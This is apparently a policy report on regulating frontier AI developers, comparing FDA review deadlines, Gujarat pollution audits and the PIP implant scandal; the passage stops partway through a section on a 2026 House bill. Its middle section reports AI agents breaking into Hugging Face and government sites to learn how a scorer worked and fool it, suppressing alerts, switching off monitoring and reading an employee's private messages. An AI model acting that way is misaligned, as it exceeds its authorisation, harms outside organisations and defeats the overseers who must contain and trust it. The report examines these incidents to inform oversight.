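In the 1950s the FDA approved most new medicines within a few months, according to the Harvard News Office (2008). Reviews became much slower after thalidomide, and by the early 1990s companies and patients were complaining about the delays. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire reviewers. In exchange, the agency agreed to meet deadlines. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The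 FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, although no law requires it to meet these deadlines.

The fees now pay for most of the work. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA spent $1.36 billion in fees and $399 million from Congress to review drugs, according to its *Financial Report to Congress*. The money supported the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff. The total is about 175 times what Congress gives CAISI each year.

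A regulator that depends on industry fees may become too friendly towards the industry, and the FDA consults drug companies, as well as patients and doctors, when developing its performance goals. As partial protection, Congress barred the FDA from collecting the fees unless its ordinary funding stays above a set level. Applicants pay when they apply, whatever the FDA decides, and the fees go into a common pool. About 80% of the target revenue comes from annual charges on approved products, but a formula sets the total, so approving one more drug adds little to the agency's revenue.

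The deadlines may have done more harm than the money. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn examined when the FDA approved new drugs and what happened to them afterwards. Once the deadlines began, approvals bunched up in the weeks just before them. The researchers then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times:

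| Later problem | Odds, compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A "black-box" warning, the FDA's strongest | 4.4 times as high | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times as high | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because safety withdrawals are rare. Drugs also could not be randomly assigned to deadlines. Reviewers may take longer over drugs with ambiguous evidence, and those drugs might cause more problems regardless of when the FDA approved them. The comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, many of which were presumably difficult too, but it also included quick and easy approvals.

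FDA officials disputed the study's data in the same journal, and the researchers stood by their finding. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and linked those decisions to later safety problems. *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) challenged that analysis too. The bunching seems well established, but its effect on safety is less certain. Still, a reviewer with an unanswered question and a week left has an obvious temptation to let the question go, and a deadline in an AI law could create the same temptation.

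### The cuts of 2025 and what followed

The FDA lost about 3,500 staff in early 2025, when the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. The agency says it lost one-fifth of its review staff that year (Gingery, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*, 2026). *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (The FDA Group, 2026) reports that in the last quarter of fiscal year 2025 the drugs centre lost 746 people and hired six, and the smaller centre for vaccines and other biological products lost 194 and hired four.

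A lack of money was not the main obstacle to replacing them. The FDA ended the fiscal year with $414 million in unspent fees, up from $297 million, and the drugs centre had filled only one of four reviewer posts it had created to handle extra work. In June 2026 officials said they wanted to hire 2,200 people across the agency and had about 600 in the hiring process. BioSpace's *FDA hiring 2,200 people to staff up after last year’s DOGE cuts* (2026) adds that departures from the drugs centre had fallen to their historical rate. But by the end of September the drugs centre had gained only ten people overall and the biologics centre had lost 36, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship* (2026). *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes the agency as still recovering in November.

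The agency's output fell much less than its staff numbers. The agency met all ten of its review goals for applications received in fiscal year 2024 and was on course to meet eight of ten for 2025. *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (Becker's, 2025) cites a bank's estimate that the share of missed deadlines rose to 11% in the third quarter of 2025, from an average of 4%. *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (BioSpace, 2026) reports that the FDA made 79 decisions in the first half of 2026, down from 85 a year earlier, but approved 26 novel drugs, up from 19. By October, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the agency was generally meeting its deadlines again.

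As with the NRC's faster reviews, these figures are reassuring about speed but are little evidence of quality. If Carpenter and his colleagues are right about deadlines, there is some reason for suspicion when an agency loses a fifth of its reviewers and still decides on time.

Political pressure was a separate problem. In 2025 the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, introduced vouchers for very fast reviews of drugs that served "national priorities", and the White House repeatedly paired them with deals in which companies cut their prices. The Independent's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil* describes staff fears that political leaders were taking decisions away from career scientists. The head of the drugs centre declined to sign approvals under the scheme, as did Sara Brenner, the principal deputy commissioner, after looking into the legal questions. Another official took over. In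 November, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the FDA had quietly shelved the scheme.

Because an approval needs an official's signature, senior staff could object to the scheme even when they could not stop it. But their jobs were insecure, and at least ten people held the top posts at the two review centres between January 2025 and May 2026. Makary resigned in May, the White House withdrew its nominee to replace him in November, and Brenner became acting commissioner again on 1 December (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). The FDA has far more staff and a much firmer legal basis than CAISI, but these advantages did not protect its leadership from upheaval.

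### An FDA for AI

Daniel Carpenter, who led the deadline study, also wrote an article on AI with Ezell. They examine the conditions that make the FDA's system possible and find that frontier AI lacks several of them. They take no position on whether that system is the best one for medicines.

A drug is the same molecule in every trial and every patient, so the FDA can combine evidence from thousands of people. But both developers and customers can change an AI model, so regulators could not be sure that an accident with one version was evidence about the others. The businesses that adapt a model may also know much less about it than its developer does. Licensed doctors and the threat of lawsuits help control how people use an approved drug, but AI has few equivalents so far.

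The harms from AI are also less familiar than those from drugs. Doctors know that many drugs can damage the liver, they know how to measure the damage, and a large trial can show how often it happens. With AI, regulators may be unable to estimate the probability of a harm they can name, and may fail to imagine others. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial tests of AI models with the stress tests that American regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

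This seems to be their most serious objection. An office could avoid part of it by measuring what a model can do instead of estimating the chance of a disaster, as AISI does when it counts how often a model completes a simulated attack. Someone would still have to decide how much ability is too much. The FDA accepts harsh side effects in a cancer drug that it would never accept in a sleeping pill, because it knows what each drug is for. That kind of judgment is harder for a general-purpose model, which has no single use to weigh its risks against.

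An AI model can be dangerous before anyone sells it because it could be stolen, whereas few people would want to steal a failed drug. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues considered requiring a licence to develop AI models, and Carpenter and Ezell also ask whether approval should begin with large training runs or with the data centres that hold the models. The FDA's control over early trials is a partial precedent, but a mistake in a Phase I trial endangers a few dozen volunteers, while a stolen model could endanger far more people.

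Enforcement is difficult even for medicines, as drug companies often fail to do the follow-up studies that the FDA requires after approval. For drugs approved in 2008, they had completed only 26 of 85 such studies five years later. *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that hundreds were still behind schedule this September. A drug company finds it hard to hide a trial because hospitals, funders and outside scientists take part, whereas an AI developer can run its tests in private. Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules would probably matter far more for AI than for medicines, because harm from a model built abroad can cross borders.

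Carpenter and Ezell do not regard these obstacles as permanent. The most valuable feature they identify in the FDA's system is the link between testing and permission. A company that needs approval has a reason to run the tests the regulator wants, how the regulator wants, and one that expects to apply again has a reason to protect its reputation. AI may already suit such a system in some ways, since frontier projects are few, expensive and hard to hide.

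Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments could start with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, and use what they learn to develop standard tests. American drug regulation grew this way over most of a century, and Congress strengthened it in 1938 and 1962 only after a medicine had hurt people. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that repeating this pattern with AI would be dangerous, since the worst accidents may be hard to recover from. *Certified Safe*, Salvador's proposal for AI type certificates, is more favourable to approval regulation but also lists preparations that should come first.

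## Judging AI developers by the incidents of 2026

During 2026, AI agents at several leading companies got into outside computer systems without permission, mostly while the companies were training or testing them. Like the old disputes over nuclear operators, these incidents show how each company behaved after something went wrong. But an examiner could have learned a lot about OpenAI, less about Anthropic and very little about Google or Meta, so ranking the companies would partly have measured how much each had disclosed.

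### OpenAI

Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 20 July, after an internal alert, OpenAI's investigators traced the attack to the company's own agents, and OpenAI announced this the next day.

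OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. The company admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed.

OpenAI allowed a limited outside investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises for the research groups METR and Redwood Research. The investigators received about 1,300 records of what agents had done and thought, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their report could not settle why nobody acted on the warning in May. It did correct OpenAI's first account, of 21 July, that the agents broke in to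 get the answers to a test (OpenAI, 2026). The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it.

After the attack, OpenAI locked away the model most responsible, paused some training of models meant for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Staff must now pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

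On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several American government websites in unexpected ways, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. That weekend Michael Parekh wrote in his technology newsletter that OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

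California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His complaint mentions Australian government sites among the other targets, and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times. No court has tested the allegations, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* points out.

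### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic says that by the end of August it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth such case in September.

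Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August. MeriTalk attributes that figure to the New York Times and does not report who first noticed the applications. Jay Clayton, who leads the president's Super Intelligence Force, said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and patch their systems. The public evidence on all these cases comes mainly from the company, officials and the press, and no outside report on them is as detailed as the one on OpenAI.

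The record for Google and Meta is even thinner. In late November the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* mentioned an unsanctioned attempt to hack a non-profit with Google's Gemini agents. It did not say who discovered the attempt or whether a person had directed it. Meta's cases concerned its agent Muse, which read an employee's private messages in the app Signal. They became public because Reuters reviewed more than 24 internal posts by employees about things Muse had done unprompted. Meta called the Signal cases isolated and blamed several of the other actions on hallucination, meaning that the model had made things up. Signal responded by blocking screenshots of its app. The Signal cases are hard to rank against the other incidents because reading an employee's messages is a different kind of failure from breaking into another company.

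### The airline test applied to two developers

The table applies the three parts of the American fitness test for airlines to OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Part of the test | Public evidence on OpenAI | Public evidence on Anthropic | What an examiner would need from inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managerial competence | Staff saw a warning in May that did not reach the right leaders; new rules for stopping runs | Misconfigured tests reached real organisations from April; first disclosure on 30 July | Whether staff follow the new rules, and who has ever stopped a run |
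| Finances | Little that answers the question | Little that answers the question | Cash in the bank, debts and contracts for computing power |
| Compliance disposition | Limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request; California alleges that it withheld information | Switched off two models to obey the June export order | Full correspondence with regulators, and incidents the company has not reported |

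The evidence on OpenAI's competence is fairly strong because the company supplied most of it. One careful examiner might see a failure of communication between teams that the new rules address, while another might see managers who kept running dangerous tests after several warnings, and would want months of proof that the rules work before accepting them. Both could cite the Three Mile Island decision, in which the commissioners credited the plant operator's reforms but judged its conduct as a pattern.

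Two examiners could also disagree about Anthropic. One might take its announcement on 30 July as evidence that the company reports its own failures. The other might conclude that Anthropic had not been checking its own tests closely, because the announcement came nine days after OpenAI's and more than three months after the first of the tests. To decide which is right, an examiner would have to know when Anthropic's staff first noticed a problem and what they did next.

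Some of these weaknesses are common to the industry. METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) concludes that no laboratory can now guarantee to contain its agents. A licensing office that required perfect containment would therefore have to refuse every developer.

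The airline rule on finances excludes revenue, so press estimates of the two companies' sales would not help. An accountant with access to the companies' books could determine within weeks whether they meet the rule. Three months of operating costs may be the wrong amount for an AI developer, because the more important expense is that of a pause. OpenAI wrote that its own pause came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". An office could ask each applicant to show that it could pay for its staff and data centres for, say, six months without releasing a new model.

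A developer's willingness to comply is the hardest part to judge from outside. In October 2025 OpenAI made concessions to California Attorney General Bonta's office over its corporate restructuring, including one that "safety will be prioritized", according to the office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The office subpoenaed the company at the end of September 2026, and seven weeks later it complained in court that it had received little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had engaged constructively and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

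A lenient examiner would point out that seven weeks gave OpenAI little time to review so many cases, and that any firm facing a lawsuit lets its lawyers redact. A stricter one would ask why OpenAI gave the state so little when it could give METR 1,300 records within weeks. The stricter examiner seems to have the better argument if the complaint is accurate, but only the full correspondence would show whether it is. Anthropic's obedience to the June export order was costly, but it is weak evidence of candour because everyone would have noticed if the company had disobeyed. California was also examining Anthropic in September, and its decision to sue only OpenAI so far does not clear Anthropic.

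Investigators with inside access could answer some of these questions. METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader on the forum LessWrong called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access air-crash investigators have. In November, OpenAI began a pilot that lets four outside groups see internal models and data, though the company can still withhold material (Inc. Russia).

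By early December, enough was public that an examiner could have justified putting conditions on both companies. OpenAI would have to prove that warnings now reach people who can stop a test, and Anthropic would have to open the records of its tests since April. The evidence does not support calling either company more responsible than the other.

### The AI Safety Index

Outsiders have tried to rank these companies before. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the best-known ranking. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff gathered public documents and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each area, using their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. These are the results for the four companies discussed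 here:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety (plans for keeping control of far more capable AI) | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ |

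The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent left its first unauthorised message on 12 May, and staff noticed the activity that month. The facts an examiner most needed therefore existed while the institute was collecting evidence, but they were internal to OpenAI, and a panel reading public documents and survey answers could not see them.

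The expert panel put OpenAI slightly ahead in risk assessment because it ran a wide range of tests and worked with many outside testers. A few weeks later, agents escaped from one of its tests. Measuring a dangerous ability and containing the model during the measurement are different skills, as AISI also found in its July test runs. The panel had advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before using them widely, which was close to the weakness the escape exposed.

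Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, the area where Anthropic got its best grade. Rewarding openness is reasonable, but it means the index partly measures how much a company publishes. Anthropic scored 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28 on a scale where a C is 2 and a B is 3, but the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the experts agreed on that order or split evenly. A company that lost a licence over such a gap would have good grounds for an appeal. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also warns that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

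The index is more convincing about large differences between companies. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. DeepSeek and Mistral had published no safety framework, and the experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. An examiner could check facts like these in a few days and would then be justified in asking those three companies much harder questions than Anthropic or OpenAI.

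### Safety frameworks and the pause pledge

The index's experts found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety group, and at Google DeepMind it is unclear who could halt a release against executives' wishes. A licensing office could find both problems by reading carefully, without knowing any machine learning.

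It would be much harder to predict whether a company will keep its promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. According to Transformer and Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

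A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But a pledge that applies only when a company is well ahead of its rivals gives the least protection when the race is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

Suppose an office had licensed Anthropic in January 2026, partly because of the pledge. Within weeks, one of the main reasons for the licence would have gone, without the company breaking any law. An annual review would have caught the change up to a year late. It would be better to make the framework a condition of the licence and require the office's consent before any major revision, much as British nuclear operators must assess a reorganisation before they carry it out.

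The office would also have to watch what companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work in August, although Anthropic had given up its pledge six months earlier and OpenAI had weakened its own. The pauses count in their favour, but less than a pause before any accident would have, because by August the companies were under heavy public pressure.

### When candour counts against a company

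Nobody knows the true number of incidents at any AI developer. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, far more than the companies had described in public. A regulator that ranked companies by their known incidents would put OpenAI last, with 80 losses of control, but that ranking would rest on incomplete counts.

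Suppose Harrow, the careful firm in the invented example, searches all the records of its agents' work and reports 80 incidents. Tern searches a tenth of its records and reports 10. If the rest of Tern's records are similar, Tern has had about 100 incidents. An office that compared the published totals would prefer Tern, and Harrow's managers would learn to search less.

A company's candour can also be used against it in court. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October report that its agents had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and its later research on how hard capable models are to supervise. He is entitled to use them, but lawyers at other AI companies will have noticed, and some will advise their clients to publish less.

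Mandatory reporting would reduce this penalty, because every developer would have to report the same kinds of event to the same office. The EU already has such a duty, yet its AI Office still learned of some cases from the press.

A reporting rule has to specify when the deadline starts. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after its investigators made the connection. If the deadline had started when any employee first saw agents reaching the internet without permission, OpenAI would have been about seven weeks late. The stricter rule would give companies a reason to make sure staff pass on warnings quickly, but it would also produce many reports of trivial events.

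Companies would also have to report how much agent activity they ran and how much of it they checked, so that the office could compare rates. They can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so the law would need to separately require them to keep records and search them. The office would also need a way to catch companies that stay silent. According to the state, OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations that its agents had got into their systems, and most of those cases had not been public. If the victims also had to report, the office could match their reports with the companies' and investigate the gaps.

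The penalty for hiding an incident should then be much heavier than the penalty for having one, as it is for an airline applicant with something to disclose. A legislature could go further and bar regulators from fining a company based solely on its own prompt report. That would encourage candour, but it could let a careless company escape punishment by confessing quickly, so the protection should not cover a repeat of a failure the company had already promised to fix.

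## When the audited firm pays its auditor

A government with too few examiners can require companies to hire private ones. Many countries already check company accounts, food safety and medical devices this way. Private auditors may know more than officials, and taxpayers don't have to pay them. But an auditor paid by the company it audits may lose a client by reporting bad news. A randomised experiment in India measured how much this conflict of interest affects pollution audits, and the PIP breast-implant scandal in Europe shows how much a certifier can miss.

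### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 factories in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered private audits of the factories most likely to pollute, because government inspections had failed. Each factory hired and paid an audit firm, which visited three times a year for about a day each time, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the board.

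The court had anticipated the conflict of interest. Every audit team needed people with degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the board had to recertify the team every two years. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. A law on AI auditors could easily include similar rules.

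These safeguards did not work. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report that regulators, auditors and factories all told them the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At the price factories paid, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The team's policy report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), adds that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit. The board did not trust the audit reports and barely reviewed them.

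### The experiment

The researchers worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 in the old system and randomly assigned 233 to a new one, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A common pool of money paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
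- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories in the old system, so that the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups:

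| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| False "compliant" readings, all pollutants (share compliant in audits minus share compliant in repeat checks) | 28.8 percentage points | About 5.4 percentage points |
| Audit readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings for airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors had evidently been inventing readings that were low enough to pass but not so low that they looked odd. The new system cut false readings by about 80%.

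Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories in the new system than at factories in the old one. The auditors therefore already knew how to measure pollution, so better training or stricter degree requirements would probably have made little difference.

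About six months after the last audits, pollution at factories in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at those in the old one, with nearly all of the difference in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the old system, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

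The board's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution at up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's power or water in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. An honest audit was therefore much riskier for an extremely dirty factory than for one slightly over the limit.

### Which part of the reform worked

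The experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat checks would have achieved alone, because every factory in the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test each separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the measures depend on each other. Auditors would still gain clients by being lenient if they weren't randomly assigned, and without repeat checks a factory could pay its assigned auditor on the side. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory tests has a reason to skip them, no matter who pays the fee.

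The effect of paying for accuracy can be partly separated from that of the other changes because the bonuses began a year later. Reported pollution at factories in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started, after allowing for trends over time. This suggests that the bonuses mattered, but the researchers did not randomise when they began, so something else could have changed that January. The evidence that the repeat checks mattered is weaker. Auditors whose work had recently been rechecked reported more accurately at factories in the old system too, perhaps because they now expected checks there.

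The researchers also tested the effect of more frequent government inspections. Recently retired engineers and scientists from the board raised the average from 1.4 to 3.1 visits a year at half of a larger group of factories. Inspectors found more violations, but costly penalties did not rise significantly and pollution did not clearly fall. The policy report's preliminary estimate was a reduction in pollution of about 0.1 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. These results suggest that extra examiners achieve little if their findings rarely lead to a penalty, though the estimates for audits and inspections are both too imprecise to prove that audits work better.

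The reform was fairly cheap, with the repeat checks costing about $180 per factory each year. The researchers put the total cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might weaken after two years if the people repeating the checks began to collude with auditors.

In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that adopt part of this design. The rules require random assignment and bar auditors from auditing their own earlier work, but leave fees to later guidelines. They also let auditors accept audits assigned by the company behind a project, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. The provisions on assignment, fees and conduct do not require anyone to repeat a sample of the audits, although government inspections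 continue and an official's report overrides an auditor's. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could damage auditors' credibility. If the Gujarat researchers are right that the parts of the design depend on each other, random assignment may work less well on its own.

The experiment covered mostly textile factories in one state, and its authors caution that the results may not apply elsewhere. But *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, cites research that found similar conflicts of interest in credit ratings, supply-chain audits and company accounts. Financial auditors tended to do worse work when a client had said it might buy other services from them. The hope of a consulting contract can therefore compromise an auditor even if the audit fee is fixed.

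### The PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants around the world. European law required a notified body to certify such implants before sale. PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, to certify its implants (Brick Court Chambers, *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case*, 2017).

TÜV Rheinland had to assess PIP's quality system, the procedures meant to control its materials and products. It also had to examine the implant's design file and inspect PIP periodically. The law allowed it to arrive unannounced and order tests, but did not routinely require either. It visited PIP eight times, always with notice, and never ordered a test of the implants or inspected the company's business records.

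From about 2001, PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical-grade gel. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from TÜV Rheinland. Surgeons noticed that an unusual number of PIP implants were rupturing, and in March 2010 inspectors from the French medicines agency visited the factory and uncovered the fraud. PIP collapsed, and a court in Marseille convicted Mas in 2013.

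Two checks might have exposed PIP, and neither required rare expertise. The company's purchase records should have shown that it was buying far too little medical-grade gel for the number of implants it made. A laboratory could also have tested the gel, as long as the auditor chose which implants to test. If PIP had chosen them, it could have submitted implants filled with medical-grade gel, much as two American generic drug makers passed their tests by submitting a competitor's product.

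Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her PIP implants removed after the fraud became public. PIP was insolvent, so she claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. Two German courts rejected her claim, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a notified body's duties were. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the EU court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records. But once it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take steps to make the manufacturer comply, as Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* explains.

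That duty is of limited use against a competent fraud. An auditor who only has to investigate after seeing evidence can meet the duty without ever looking where the evidence would be, and so miss the fraud.

The judges also held that the purpose of a notified body's work is to protect patients, but they left national courts to decide whether patients could sue. Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU* points out that those courts apply different rules. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, whereas the Paris Court of Appeal found in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

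An EU regulation on medical devices, which has applied since May 2021, directly addresses the gaps in inspections. Notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the devices. PIP's fraud lasted about nine years, so this rule would have required at least one surprise visit during that time. National authorities must also review a sample of the notified bodies' assessments. But manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers, and can look for another if they find theirs too strict. The regulation strengthens the checks but, unlike the Gujarat reform, leaves the incentives mostly unchanged.

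### When private audit can be trusted

A company that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one without bribing anyone. Tern, the careless AI firm in the invented example, would look for an auditor who reads its written policies but never asks who is doing the missing safety chief's job. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. Random assignment has a drawback, though, because an auditor learns more about a complicated company each year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when the auditor needs a lot of time to understand the client.

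An auditor's pay should not depend on its findings, and it should cover the full cost of the work. A levy on the whole industry could meet both conditions without state funding. A high fee would achieve little without supervision, since the auditor could keep the extra money.

Repeating a sample of the checks gives auditors a reason to be careful even when the regulator cannot watch them. The repeat visits in Gujarat were unannounced, and the people who made them never competed for the same audits. A good reputation is a weaker safeguard. Duflo and colleagues expect large, well-known auditors to have more to lose from a false report, but they note that in the United States this has not been enough without supervision. It was not enough at TÜV Rheinland, which was also a well-known company.

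Finally, the regulator has to be able to recognise a bad audit. In Gujarat this was fairly easy once someone checked, because the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant and a second team could repeat the auditor's measurements at the same place with the same method. If an auditor's numbers were consistently lower than the second team's, the auditor was probably cheating or careless.

An AI evaluation is much harder to check this way. Two honest teams can get different results from the same model, depending on how they prompt it. A regulator that saw only the two scores would not know whether the first auditor had been dishonest, unskilled or unlucky. It could not safely pay auditors for accuracy either, because it would need a trustworthy result to compare with theirs. Judgements about management or candour do not produce a score to compare.

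A regulator that repeats one private audit in five still needs far fewer people than one that does every audit itself, but they need the same range of skills. The United States has five to ten frontier developers, so repeating a fifth of the yearly audits would mean one or two a year, and even one would require specialists in biology, hacking and security.

The regulator could hire outsiders for this, as the Gujarat researchers hired engineering colleges. But it would then have to choose them and decide whom to believe when they disagreed with the auditor. An official who knows nothing about testing AI models could only compare qualifications or trust whichever team sounded more confident.

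Someone also has to tell auditors what to examine. European law at the time of the PIP fraud directed TÜV Rheinland's attention to procedures and design files, but the problem was in the implants' gel. The FAA's arrangement with Boeing's employees also directed too little attention to MCAS. Even an honest auditor can miss problems if its instructions are poor, and a government needs its own experts to recognise poor instructions.

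## Licensed private auditors for AI

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that would make the largest AI developers hire private auditors, known in the bill as independent verification organisations. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July as H.R. 9925. The Department of Commerce would license the auditors. Developers would not need a licence, although the larger ones would have to register. Officials would therefore have to judge whether auditors are competent and independent, not whether developers are responsible.

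### Which companies, and which checks

The bill defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Two higher tiers depend on money, counted over three years and across affiliated companies.

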